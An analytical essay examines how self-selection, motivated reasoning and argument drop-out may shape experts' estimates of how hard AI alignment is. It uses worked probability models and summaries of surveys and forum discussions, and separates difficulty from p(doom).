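# Selection Effects and Motivated Reasoning in Beliefs About How Hard AI Alignment Is

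## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be once systems far exceed human abilities, and the disagreement is unusually wide for a technical question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people who work on machine learning or AI safety, cites the two ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero.

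No experiment can now settle how hard AI alignment is, because the systems in question do not exist yet. Governments, donors and ordinary readers therefore rely on the judgement of people who have spent years on the problem, most of whom have a personal stake in the answer. That stake may be a research career, a cause, a reputation for having been right early, or a salary at an AI company (also called a lab), meaning a firm that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anyone who gains or loses by the answer to a question they have to judge has a conflict of interest. Optimists and pessimists accuse each other of letting that conflict shape their estimates. The accusation is an empirical claim that people's estimates of difficulty lean toward answers that make their own work look worthwhile, and the same tests apply whichever side makes it.

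### Difficulty is not p(doom)

Alignment difficulty is how much work and understanding it would take to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a post that builds on a thread by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, puts this on a scale according to which technique would be enough. At level 1, nothing special is needed. At level 2, developers need only be careful in applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. At the middle levels, developers need AI help to supervise work that humans cannot check unaided, and then tools that inspect a model's internal processes. At level 9, developers would have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10 the task is impossible in principle. A footnote restricts the scale to technical difficulty, as opposed to how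 hard it is to keep humanity safe from AI overall.

Even on this scale, the word "hard" needs a standard. A strict standard requires a method that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes, while a laxer one requires only a method good enough to align a system that can then take over alignment research. The post attributes the laxer standard to the alignment researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues, who think that nobody has an indefinitely scalable method or needs one yet. Two people who agree about every technique on the list could still disagree about whether the problem is hard or manageable because they use different standards.

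Public argument is mostly about a different quantity, p(doom). A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It depends on how hard alignment is and on much else, as an invented example shows.

Ana and Ben agree about how hard alignment is. Both think that if somebody builds very capable AI, the chance of catastrophe is 10% after a careful effort at alignment and 60% after a rushed one. Ana thinks a rushed effort is 80% likely and is 90% sure that somebody will build such AI. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%), or 45%. Ben thinks a careful effort is 80% likely and is only 50% sure that anybody will build it. His p(doom) is 0.5 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%), or 10%. An onlooker would think Ana was more pessimistic about alignment, even though she and Ben agree about it. Carla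 considers the technical problem close to hopeless. She expects an 80% chance of catastrophe whatever the effort, but only a one-in-eight chance that anybody will build such AI, so her p(doom) is also 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, has made the same complaint. In a thread that the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he objects that "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models" and asks for "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given a stated course of action. The post recommends at least giving separate figures for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and for the risk all things considered. But a commenter replies that developers will be using other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger.

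A single researcher with one view of the technical problem can give very different estimates of the risk of AI takeover, depending on how much effort goes into preventing it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% in a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

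A person's p(doom) can also change because they calculate it differently. Robins (2025) gave his estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and his later post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised it more than sixfold. New evidence accounted for a modest part of the rise. Most of it came from dropping a method of discounting his own arguments, which had reduced his estimate of the risk by more than a factor of ten and which he had come to think was wrong. The difference between the two figures therefore mostly doesn't reflect a change of mind about alignment.

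A better-worded question can still fail to isolate how hard alignment is. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. One question, reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, asked how likely it is that the future loses much of its value because humanity does not do enough technical safety research. This is closer to a measure of difficulty than p(doom) is, but a respondent could give a low answer either because they think the problem is easy or because they expect plenty of research to be done.

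The number still seems useful for deciding how much to worry, and one commenter on the same post thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss AI takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate. But p(doom) becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of how hard a person thinks alignment is, and then explains that supposed belief by the person's job. Ana's 45%, for example, might reflect a low opinion of governments rather than a belief that alignment is hard.

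### Four reasons why a group may lean one way

If 90% of the staff at a safety institute said alignment is hard, but only half of comparable researchers elsewhere agreed, the gap could have at least four explanations, and only some of them involve bad reasoning.

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when something related to the conclusion filters the people or arguments an observer sees. It is called *self-selection* when people's own choices to enter, stay in or leave a group do the filtering, and the part that comes from leaving is called *attrition*. The institute may have attracted people who already held the view, in which case every member of staff might believe exactly what they would have believed in another career.

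*Motivated reasoning* is an unconscious tendency to reach conclusions that are comfortable or useful to the reasoner. The staff may have arrived undecided and drifted toward the view that makes their work worthwhile. Motivated reasoning differs from confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour what one already believes when seeking, weighing or recalling evidence. Motivated reasoning is one cause of confirmation bias, but people also favour beliefs they already hold when they have no stake in them.

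*Saying what one does not believe.* Some of the staff may privately think the problem is manageable but keep quiet about it, or say the opposite, because donors or colleagues expect it. This affects what they say, but their beliefs may still be sound.

The staff may lean the way they do because they *know more*. They have read the arguments and run the experiments, and perhaps anyone who did the same would come to agree with them. If so, their lean is a reason to take their view seriously.

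The four explanations can be distinguished by different evidence. If selection is at work, people's views already differ from those of their peers before they join. Under motivated reasoning, views shift after people acquire a stake, and they shift in opposite directions for people whose employers have opposing interests. Insincerity should produce a gap between signed and anonymous answers. If insiders know more, outsiders with nothing to gain should move toward the insiders' views once they learn the same things. Real groups will have a mix of all four, and a poll taken on a single day can rarely separate them.

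In the Field survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the ideas of the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Field treats the disagreement as a gap in knowledge and concludes that efforts to communicate AI safety should begin with the concepts.

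Selection explains the same figures just as well. People who already worry about AI are the ones who read about instrumental convergence, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single AI safety fellowship, whose applicants presumably took the risk seriously before they applied. The safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people at most. Only about a tenth of those who received the survey answered it, so the results may also suffer from non-response bias, where those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with the concepts of empirical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that worry comes from knowing too little about how the systems work.

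### What the origin of a belief can show

Proving that a researcher believes alignment is hard because her career depends on it would not show that alignment is easy. An engineer who sells flood barriers has a motive to believe the river will rise, but it may still rise. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how its holder came to hold it. If evidence of bias leads a listener to disregard the researcher's testimony, he should return to the view he held before he heard it.

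When a speaker offers an argument, the listener can also check it, and her motives have no bearing on whether its steps hold. Her bias matters more the more he has to take on trust. Listeners have to take a lot on trust about alignment, because the arguments are long and depend on judgements about systems that nobody has built, and few listeners have time to work through them. Much of what experts tell the public is therefore testimony, a bare verdict of "hard" or "easy", and the listener has to decide how much weight to give it.

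### What a biased verdict is still worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. According to probability theory, a listener should multiply his starting odds that the claim is true by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further it is from 1, the more the odds change.

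Suppose an unbiased judge says "easy" 80% of the time when alignment is easy and 20% of the time when it is hard. Her verdict of "easy" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A listener who started at even odds should move to four to one, a credence of 80% that alignment is easy. A verdict of "hard" is equally strong evidence in the other direction.

If bias now turns half of all her "hard" verdicts into "easy", she says "easy" 90% of the time when alignment is easy (the original 80% plus half of the other 20%) and 60% of the time when it is hard (the original 20% plus half of the other 80%). The ratio for "easy" falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the same listener should go only from 50% to 60%. She says "hard" 40% of the time when alignment is hard and 10% of the time when it is easy. Both rates are half what they were, so the ratio for "hard" is still 4, and statements against interest keep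 their weight as evidence.

| Share of "hard" verdicts that bias turns into "easy" | Ratio for "easy" | Credence in "easy" after hearing "easy", from 50% | Ratio for "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% | 4 |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 68% | 4 |
| Half | 1.5 | 60% | 4 |
| Three quarters | 1.2 | 54% | 4 |
| All | 1 | 50% | she never says it |

The ratio in the last column stays at 4 only if bias flips correct and mistaken "hard" verdicts equally often, and it may well not. Weak evidence is easier to explain away than strong evidence, and a judge who wrongly concludes "hard" will often have had weak evidence. If bias flips three quarters of her mistaken "hard" verdicts and only a quarter of her correct ones, the ratio for "hard" rises to 0.6/0.05, or 12. A "hard" verdict from her should then count for more than the same verdict from a neutral judge.

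Knowledge can also make up for bias. Suppose an expert would be right 90% of the time without bias, and the same bias flips half of her "hard" verdicts to "easy". She then says "easy" 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 55% of the time if it is hard, a ratio of about 1.7. For an amateur who has no stake and is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. So the fact that insiders have a stake is not enough to make outsiders better guides.

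The right discount depends on which of the four histories is true. If the judge is insincere, the reduced ratio applies to what she says in public, and a candid private remark has the full ratio of 4. If she is a motivated reasoner, her private remarks need the same discount as her public ones, because the belief itself has shifted. Selection changes which judges remain to be counted. Suppose a company employs a hundred unbiased judges and everyone who concludes "hard" resigns. Those who remain will be unanimous for "easy" whether alignment is easy or hard, so their unanimity has a ratio of 1, although each of them reasoned honestly. The number who resigned is informative, because it should be about 20 if alignment is easy and about 80 if it is hard.

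All these percentages are stipulated, and for alignment nobody can replace them with measured ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a probability from a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in prediction, is useful in ordinary matters because when such a person says 17% about hundreds of events, roughly 17% of them happen. Estimates of alignment difficulty have no comparable record of settled cases behind them, so a listener has to guess how good a judge is and how strongly her interests bias her. The listener also has to know the direction of the bias, which can be less obvious than it looks. A company that warns about its own technology may be putting customers off, or it may be advertising how powerful the technology is.

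## Which beliefs about difficulty flatter whose work

AI safety researchers have a motive to avoid believing that alignment is hopeless, because they would then have to believe that they were wasting their time. People often get the direction of this bias wrong, usually by suspecting that researchers gain from making alignment look as hard as possible.

### Technical safety researchers

Safety research is worth doing to the extent that it changes the outcome. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben think careful work can reduce the risk by 50 percentage points. Carla expects the same risk whatever the effort, so in her view alignment research achieves nothing.

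A simple model shows where extra work matters most. Suppose each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The probability of success, S, then follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(d − x))

Here x is the total effort people put in and d is the difficulty of the problem in the same units. When effort equals difficulty, the probability of success, S, is 0.5. The slope of the curve is S(1 − S), so a little more effort helps most at S = 0.5, where the slope is 0.25. At S = 0.01 or S = 0.99, the slope is only about 0.01, roughly 1/25 as large. For example, a research programme that raises the odds of success by a tenth turns a 50% chance into about 52.4%, but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to a chance of 1% or 99%.

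The peak is broad, though. At S = 0.2 or 0.8, the product is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of the maximum. So a researcher who wants to feel useful has a strong reason to avoid believing that alignment is trivial or hopeless, but little reason to prefer 50% to 70%. A different curve would put the peak elsewhere, but work that cannot change the outcome has no value under any curve.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It describes optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient, pessimistic ones, where the problem is essentially unsolvable, and intermediate ones, where success takes a substantial scientific effort. It expects safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenarios. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* likewise recommends putting more effort into alignment research at intermediate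 levels, and warns that at the pessimistic end even decades of intense work may not be enough.

Some beliefs about difficulty flatter researchers in a particular specialty. According to Anthropic, if the problem is "medium-easy", researchers can make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. If it is "medium-hard", mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, may be the best bet. Interpretability researchers would therefore be flattered by the belief that alignment is just hard enough for the simpler methods to fail. *A central AI alignment problem* says that humanity could solve technical problems this hard if it tried, but that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". That belief may be true, but it would also flatter anyone who does work on them.

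### Company staff, campaigners and critics

Safety staff at an AI company share the interest in moderate difficulty, but they also need the solution to require the large models their employer has. Anthropic argues that it does, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change with scale. If researchers could solve alignment on small models, the safety case for working at a frontier company would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if safety and capabilities work were incompatible. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by AE Studio, reports that alignment researchers generally rejected that idea. Their view is convenient for company staff, although the survey reports it for alignment researchers in general. Pay and equity may pull company staff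 further towards optimism.

Anthropic concedes that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it is referring to its expectation that AI will progress rapidly and have large effects. It thinks alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it describes a role for itself in each case. In a pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and sound the alarm. A company with useful work to do in every scenario has less reason to favour any one of them. A sceptic could reply that uncertainty is also convenient, because it justifies building the next model to find out how hard alignment is.

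A capabilities engineer, whose job is to make models more powerful, would prefer alignment to be easy, because if it is very hard, his own work might be bringing a catastrophe closer. But he can also think of alignment as somebody else's problem, which requires no view about its difficulty. He might say in a survey that alignment is fairly hard and still trust the safety team to handle it, so a question about difficulty alone could miss his bias.

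For someone who campaigns to halt AI development, the most useful belief is that alignment is too hard to solve in time, though not necessarily impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the campaigner's interests with the safety researcher's. Clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, would justify far more safety funding. Clear evidence that it is impossible would leave an enforced pause as the only rational course. Both people lose if alignment turns out to be easy, but they differ on how hard they want it to be. Donors who pay for advocacy may strengthen the campaigner's preference.

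A critic who has spent years calling worries about alignment science fiction would like there to be no real problem. Even moderate difficulty would embarrass the critic and draw attention away from whatever the critic thinks matters more.

| Group | Flattering belief | What to expect if interest shapes belief |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | Hard, but solvable with more work like theirs | Few think it trivial or hopeless; specialists' estimates of difficulty match their methods |
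| Safety staff at AI companies | Solvable by careful people with frontier models | More optimism than independent safety researchers show, and more emphasis on access to large models |
| Capabilities engineers | Easy, or somebody else's problem | Low estimates of difficulty, or little interest in the question |
| Campaigners for a halt | Too hard to solve in time | Agreement with safety researchers that it isn't easy, but a much lower chance of solving it in time |
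| Critics of the whole concern | Not a real problem | Estimates of risk near zero that barely move as systems improve |

### Explanations that fit any answer

The trouble with this method is that a flattering motive can be found for almost any belief. This problem came up in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about why superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI well below AI experts' estimate. One commenter blamed a "giant financial and status incentive" for safety workers to inflate the dangers. Another said that the study had recruited experts on AI, many of whom seemed to have thought about extinction little more than the typical AI researcher, though this commenter later became less sure of that. If the second commenter's original point was right, the first commenter's explanation applied mostly to people who were not in the study.

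A third commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objected that explanations of this kind are "so easy to vary". AI developers gain profit and status by playing the risk down, so the same kind of explanation would work just as well for low estimates. Someone could also use the same argument to dismiss experts on nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might account for part of the gap, but wanted more evidence before believing that it did.

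This objection applies to the table too. Someone could just as plausibly say that safety researchers gain from extreme alarm because it attracts donations, or from optimism because hope is pleasant. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* also reports that two critics, Matthew and Ege, suspect motivated reasoning because people in AI safety reach the same conclusion by many widely different arguments. If they had all used one argument, a critic could have called it groupthink. Ege does offer a standard of comparison, saying that groups usually have a couple of big arguments for what they expect, but a real danger with several causes would also produce many arguments.

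Fixing the prediction in advance answers much of the objection. Before looking at anyone's estimates, whoever proposes a motive should write down which group it affects, in which direction, and what result would count against it. The table predicts, for example, that campaigners for a halt and technical safety researchers will agree that alignment is not easy but disagree about whether anyone can solve it in time. If the two groups gave the same chance of solving it in time, the prediction would have failed. Rescuing it with a new motive would be cheating, because an explanation that fits every possible result equally well gains no support from any of them.

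The Field survey shows why it matters whether a critic makes a prediction in advance. A critic might have predicted that industry salaries make people dismiss catastrophic risk. Industry respondents were slightly more dismissive than academics, but the gap between academics and safety researchers was much larger, which is poor support for the salary theory. A critic who had made no prediction could still explain the result by saying that academics also have careers to protect, and the data couldn't rule that out.

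Even a successful prediction would not establish the cause. The post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a formal proof by Little (2025) that applies when an observer does not know people's prior beliefs and has only a stand-in for their motives, such as political party. In these cases, a perfectly rational person with no motive but different prior beliefs would reach exactly the same opinions. A job title is also a stand-in for motive, so if campaigners turn out to be the gloomiest group, the job may have made them gloomy or may have attracted people who already were.

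Psychologists can avoid this problem by assigning motives at random. In an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), which *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* also describes, participants took a personality test. The experimenters told them, falsely, that their personality matched some national character and assigned them to a team such as "team France". Even this weak loyalty had a small but statistically clear effect on their judgements. Nobody can assign alignment careers at random, but a rough substitute would be to ask applicants how hard they think alignment is before a job begins, ask again a year later, and compare those who got the job with those who narrowly missed it.

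### Whether safety researchers gain by exaggerating

Commenters in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* also disputed whether the incentive exists. One was baffled by the talk of giant incentives, since AI safety research would not be among the top thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. Someone replied that a safety researcher's job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Another commenter thought the job security point made little sense, because people at these organisations have talents and experience that are in demand elsewhere, but allowed that status might be a more reasonable worry.

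Much of this argument confuses whether anyone would enter the field for money with whether someone already in it would lose something if the danger vanished. A modest salary settles only the first question. Financially, a researcher stands to lose the difference between her current pay and that of her best alternative job, which for a good machine learning engineer may be small or even negative. Her reputation is harder to transfer to another job, and ten years of respected work on deceptive AI systems would count for much less if such systems turned out never to be a problem.

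So a status incentive seems more plausible than a financial one, at least for people with marketable skills. This is less true of people whose skills are specific to AI risk. Neither incentive clearly favours unlimited exaggeration, because a researcher needs other people to believe both that the danger is serious and that her research can reduce it.

### Despair and the clear-sighted pessimist

Some beliefs about difficulty don't obviously flatter the people who hold them. Yudkowsky has spent his career on alignment, and in 2022 he published a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that post, summarises his view that alignment is extremely hard, humanity is very likely doomed, and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On the S(1 − S) curve, this is close to the least flattering belief an alignment researcher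 could hold about his own field.

One could save the theory by saying that despair flatters him in some other way. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* suggests that motivated reasoning could come from wanting a bright future, but also from seeing oneself as farsighted or "willing to look doom in the face". This is psychologically plausible, but if hope and despair can both be explained as flattering, no estimate of difficulty could be evidence against the theory.

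The identity explanation can be tested by its predictions. If it is right, despair should be more common where friends and colleagues admire it, and people with a public reputation for pessimism should resist good news more than bad. Someone who despairs privately among cheerful colleagues would fit it poorly. Resistance to good news alone would not confirm it, however. Violet Hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who reached a pessimistic conclusion through faulty reasoning may resist correction simply because it is hard to admit they did badly at a task they care about. In the same comment, Violet Hour grants that there are plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions.

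Researchers who despair may also value their work more than the curve implies, because Yudkowsky's post recommended maximising the log odds of survival, which is the logarithm of S/(1 − S). On the logistic curve that quantity is just x − d, so each unit of effort adds the same amount however poor the chances are. A programme that raises the odds by a tenth scores about 0.095 whether S is 0.5 or 0.01. Someone who adopts this measure can believe that humanity is almost certainly doomed and still find their work worthwhile. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, calls the framing "demotivating and depressing".

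The later history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is more informative because the order of events is known. MIRI made its name in technical research, but in its 2024 strategy update it wrote that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on. A commenter on the announcement agreed that technical work was very unlikely to keep up with AI capabilities, but wondered whether staff who may have been hired partly for their optimism about solving alignment could adapt to the new strategy.

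Yudkowsky despaired two years before his research institute changed its work, so he wasn't simply believing whatever made its current work worthwhile. He wasn't disinterested even in 2022, because he already had a reputation as a pessimist. But his pessimism now supports the institute's main activity, so a listener should give it less weight today than when it counted against the institute's own research.

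## How self-selection shapes opinion in the safety field

People who think alignment is easy rarely make a career of it, so those who work in the field are likely to be more worried than the population they came from, even if they all reason perfectly well. Similarly, people who find an argument weak stop studying it, so the people who know it best are mostly those who found it convincing from the start.

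### Who joins

Suppose a large group of people have the skills for alignment research, and each has a rough estimate of the probability that even a careful effort to align very capable AI would fail. Everyone whose estimate is above some threshold joins the field, and the rest do something else.

Credences can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it is easier to work in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A credence of 50% has log-odds of 0, a credence of 10% has about −2.2, and a credence of 90% has about +2.2. Log-odds have no limits, so they can follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely people differ), and only people above a threshold t join, the mean among those who join is

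μ + σ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (t − μ)/σ

Here a is the distance from the mean to the threshold, in standard deviations. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The share of people who join is therefore 1 − Φ(a).

Suppose the median credence is 10% and σ is 1.5, so that about two-thirds of people fall between 2% and 33%. A threshold of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, so a is (−1.39 + 2.20)/1.5, or 0.54, which gives φ(a) = 0.345 and 1 − Φ(a) = 0.294. About 29% of people join the field, and their mean log-odds is −2.20 + 1.5 × 0.345/0.294, or −0.44, which corresponds to a credence of 39%. Selection alone therefore makes the field's typical estimate almost four times the population's.

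The size of the effect depends on how much people disagreed to begin with.

| Standard deviation, σ | Range that holds about two-thirds of people | Share who join | Average credence of those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% to 19% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 4% to 23% | 21% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 2% to 33% | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | 1% to 45% | 34% | 49% |

The median is 10% and the threshold is 20% in every row. Self-selection has the largest effect when opinions vary widely, as they do about alignment.

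Far fewer than 29% of capable people become alignment researchers, because most of those above the threshold have other plans. This doesn't change the average among those who join, as long as those plans are unrelated to how hard people think alignment is. The effect doesn't require a sharp threshold either. If the chance of joining only doubles whenever the odds a person gives to failure quadruple, the whole bell curve for those who join moves up by σ²/2, and their average is about 25%, still two and a half times the population's. Employers who prefer like-minded applicants would add to the effect.

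People who think the problem hopeless, as Carla does, also have a reason to stay away. If everyone above an upper limit u stays away, the mean becomes μ + σ · (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (Φ(b) − Φ(a)), where b = (u − μ)/σ. With a limit of 80%, the field loses only about 3% of its recruits and the mean falls from 39% to 38%. With a limit of 60%, it loses 14% and the mean falls to 34%, and with a limit of 50%, it loses about a quarter and the mean falls to 31%.

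In this example, the missing optimists affect the field's average much more than the missing pessimists do, but only because the population started out fairly optimistic. If the population were centred on 50%, the effects of the 20% and 80% limits would cancel out, and the field would have the same average as everyone else. So we can't assume that self-selection always makes safety researchers too gloomy. The direction of the effect depends on what people believed before anyone joined the field, which nobody has measured.

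Self-selection may continue after people join the field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post-mortem on the field's progress, argues that the field selects for researchers who work on easy problems. If so, the people with the most results would be those working on parts of the problem that look tractable, and the field could come to underrate the parts that nobody is working on. This is difficult to check because researchers disagree about which problems are hard.

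### Who stays outside

People who think the risk is high may leave general forecasting for safety work, which lowers the average estimate among the forecasters who stay. This may help explain why safety researchers often look alarmist beside calmer experts such as professional forecasters. In the example, if everyone above 20% leaves, those who leave average 39% and those who stay average 5%. An observer who compared these averages would think that two groups of experts had studied the question and reached opposite conclusions, when both groups came from one population whose average was 10%.

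In a less extreme case, where only one in ten of the worried forecasters leaves, those who leave still average 39%, but the average among those who stay falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. A small field can draw a very unrepresentative group from a large one without much changing the large field's average. Self-selection could therefore explain much of the safety researchers' high estimates but very little of the forecasters' low ones. Attributing the low estimates to self-selection would require evidence that a large share of the worried forecasters had left.

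Capabilities engineers also chose their jobs. If people who put the chance of failure above 20% refuse to build more powerful systems, those who agree to do it might average 5% before they start work. In that case, an optimistic consensus among engineers needs the same discount as a pessimistic one among safety researchers.

### Who hears the arguments out

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which the economist Philip Trammell describes how successive rounds of argument can filter listeners. Someone encounters an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money, and listens to a first round of arguments for it. How strong they seem to her is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero across listeners. She leaves if they seem too weak; otherwise, she raises her remaining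 objections and hears another round in reply. After a few rounds, most of the remaining listeners can be believers even if the claim is false, because the later arguments reached only people whom the earlier ones had impressed.

The errors average zero among everyone who listens, but the people who stay tend to be those who overrated the arguments. The formula for people joining the field applies here too. If 70% stay after a round, they have overrated its arguments by an average of half a standard deviation of the error. If only 30% stay, the average is nearly 1.2 standard deviations. Weaker arguments keep fewer people, so those who remain have overrated them by more.

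The filter is a bigger problem when the argument has several steps that each seem plausible by themselves. A typical argument that alignment is hard might say that AI systems will far exceed human abilities, that they will pursue goals, that training won't reliably give them the intended goals, and that developers won't be able to correct the mistake afterwards. If 70% of listeners accept each step, regardless of what they think of the others, and anyone who rejects a step leaves, about 24% remain after all four.

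| Step | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |

Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a four-step argument, each step persuades 70% of those who hear it, and anyone unpersuaded leaves. Of the 343 people who hear the last step, 70% believe the conclusion. If all 1,000 had to stay to the end, only 24% would believe it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). About 240 people end up believing it either way, but letting people leave removes most of the sceptics from the group that can claim to have heard the whole argument. With ten steps that each persuade 90% of listeners, 90% of those who hear the last step believe the conclusion, compared with 35% if everyone has to stay.

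Trammell points out that believers in this situation feel very secure. They know that most people who have engaged with the arguments agree with them, and that each sceptic gave up at a step most people accept, so each sceptic's reason looks mistaken. They can't see how the sceptics would have reacted to the remaining steps. About two-thirds of the people who left at step 1 would also have rejected at least one later step, so answering their stated objection would not have won most of them over.

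The share of believers among the well informed may also not help us judge whether an early step is sound. Suppose step 2 is so weak that only 40% of listeners accept it. Then only 196 people reach the last step, but 70% of them still accept it. The figure that believers are likely to cite stays the same, while the share of a captive audience that would believe the conclusion falls from 24% to 14%. Anyone who wants to judge the argument from people's reactions needs to know how many left at each step.

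The same selection affects optimism. The case that alignment is manageable also has several steps, for instance that present methods will keep working on stronger models, that developers will notice when the methods fail, and that developers will have time to fix them. The people who know this case in most detail are likely to be those who found its first steps convincing.

### Objections to the drop-out model

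How much the filter exaggerates support depends partly on the assumption that people judge each step independently. A listener who is generous to one argument about AI is probably generous to the next. In the most extreme case, 70% of people accept every step and 30% accept none. Everyone who gets past step 1 is then a believer, but so are 70% of a captive audience, so the filter exaggerates support much less. Real listeners are presumably somewhere in between. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, questioned a different assumption, that people hear the arguments in sequence and leave when one annoys them. He thought it would make little difference if people instead sampled all the arguments at different rates and got fed up with the whole subject.

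Raemon, another commenter, made a more basic objection, that the model counts votes on arguments when one can read the arguments themselves. Raemon at first hesitated to accept that AI risk was a big deal, because the arguments were complicated and a clever arguer might make a false case sound convincing. Raemon's mind changed over about four years, partly from reading critics such as the economist Robin Hanson and concluding that they hadn't addressed or even understood the main points. Raemon has since seen critics who engage with most of the real points, and thinks that some of them offer a different way of looking at the problem but that none has shown the danger is small.

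This is a fair objection, since a rebuttal that misses the point is some evidence that a good rebuttal is hard to find. Noosphere89 agreed but replied that the selection effect still limits how much anyone can learn this way. Raemon's experience is also close to what the model predicts for a believer, since each sceptic's reason for leaving seems wrong to a believer. The experience would be stronger evidence if critics had misdescribed the argument, which a neutral reader can check, than if they had described it correctly and rejected a step that Raemon found plausible.

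The filter can also help a movement survive criticism. In an exchange with Noosphere89 reproduced in the post's comments, 1a3orn compared it to an advance-fee scam, whose implausible story puts off sceptical people early so that the scammer deals only with likely victims. A belief system with a bad opening argument, or an abrasive leader, will have fewer people to refute its later claims. If only 10% of listeners accepted step 1 in the table, 15 people would reject the last step instead of 103. Noosphere89 had assumed that everybody was sincerely looking for the truth. 1a3orn answered that no one need intend the effect, because belief systems with this structure tend to outlast the others. A related worry is that the people who remain also write the next round of arguments.

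A small and insular group may still be right. Noosphere89 notes that in some fields a few exceptional people do much of the important work, and most others may find an argument too difficult to follow. From outside, such a group looks just like one that has fooled itself by filtering out its critics. But a passage that Noosphere89 quotes suggests that exceptional ability matters less in machine learning, where experiment and engineering have been enormously influential, than in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. A safety researcher who says that most machine learning experts disagree because they can't follow the reasoning therefore has a weaker case than a theoretical physicist who makes the same claim about physicists.

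### Knowledge also selects

Someone who never becomes an engineer because she thinks bridges are too dangerous to build has not studied bridges. Her absence from the profession makes engineers look more confident than the public, but that does not mean they should give her opinion the same weight as their own. The same applies to a programmer who has never looked into alignment because he assumes it is trivial. Adding him to a poll of safety researchers would make the sample more representative, but the average opinion would be less informed.

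The bridge example is less convincing when people leave because of what they have learned. Suppose an AI researcher in the 1990s thought about the project, decided it was dangerous and changed careers. Or imagine two students who each spend a year on alignment. One concludes that it is hopeless and becomes a doctor. The other thinks it looks feasible and becomes a researcher. After ten years, only the second student counts as an expert. She does know more, but she went on to acquire that knowledge because she was initially optimistic.

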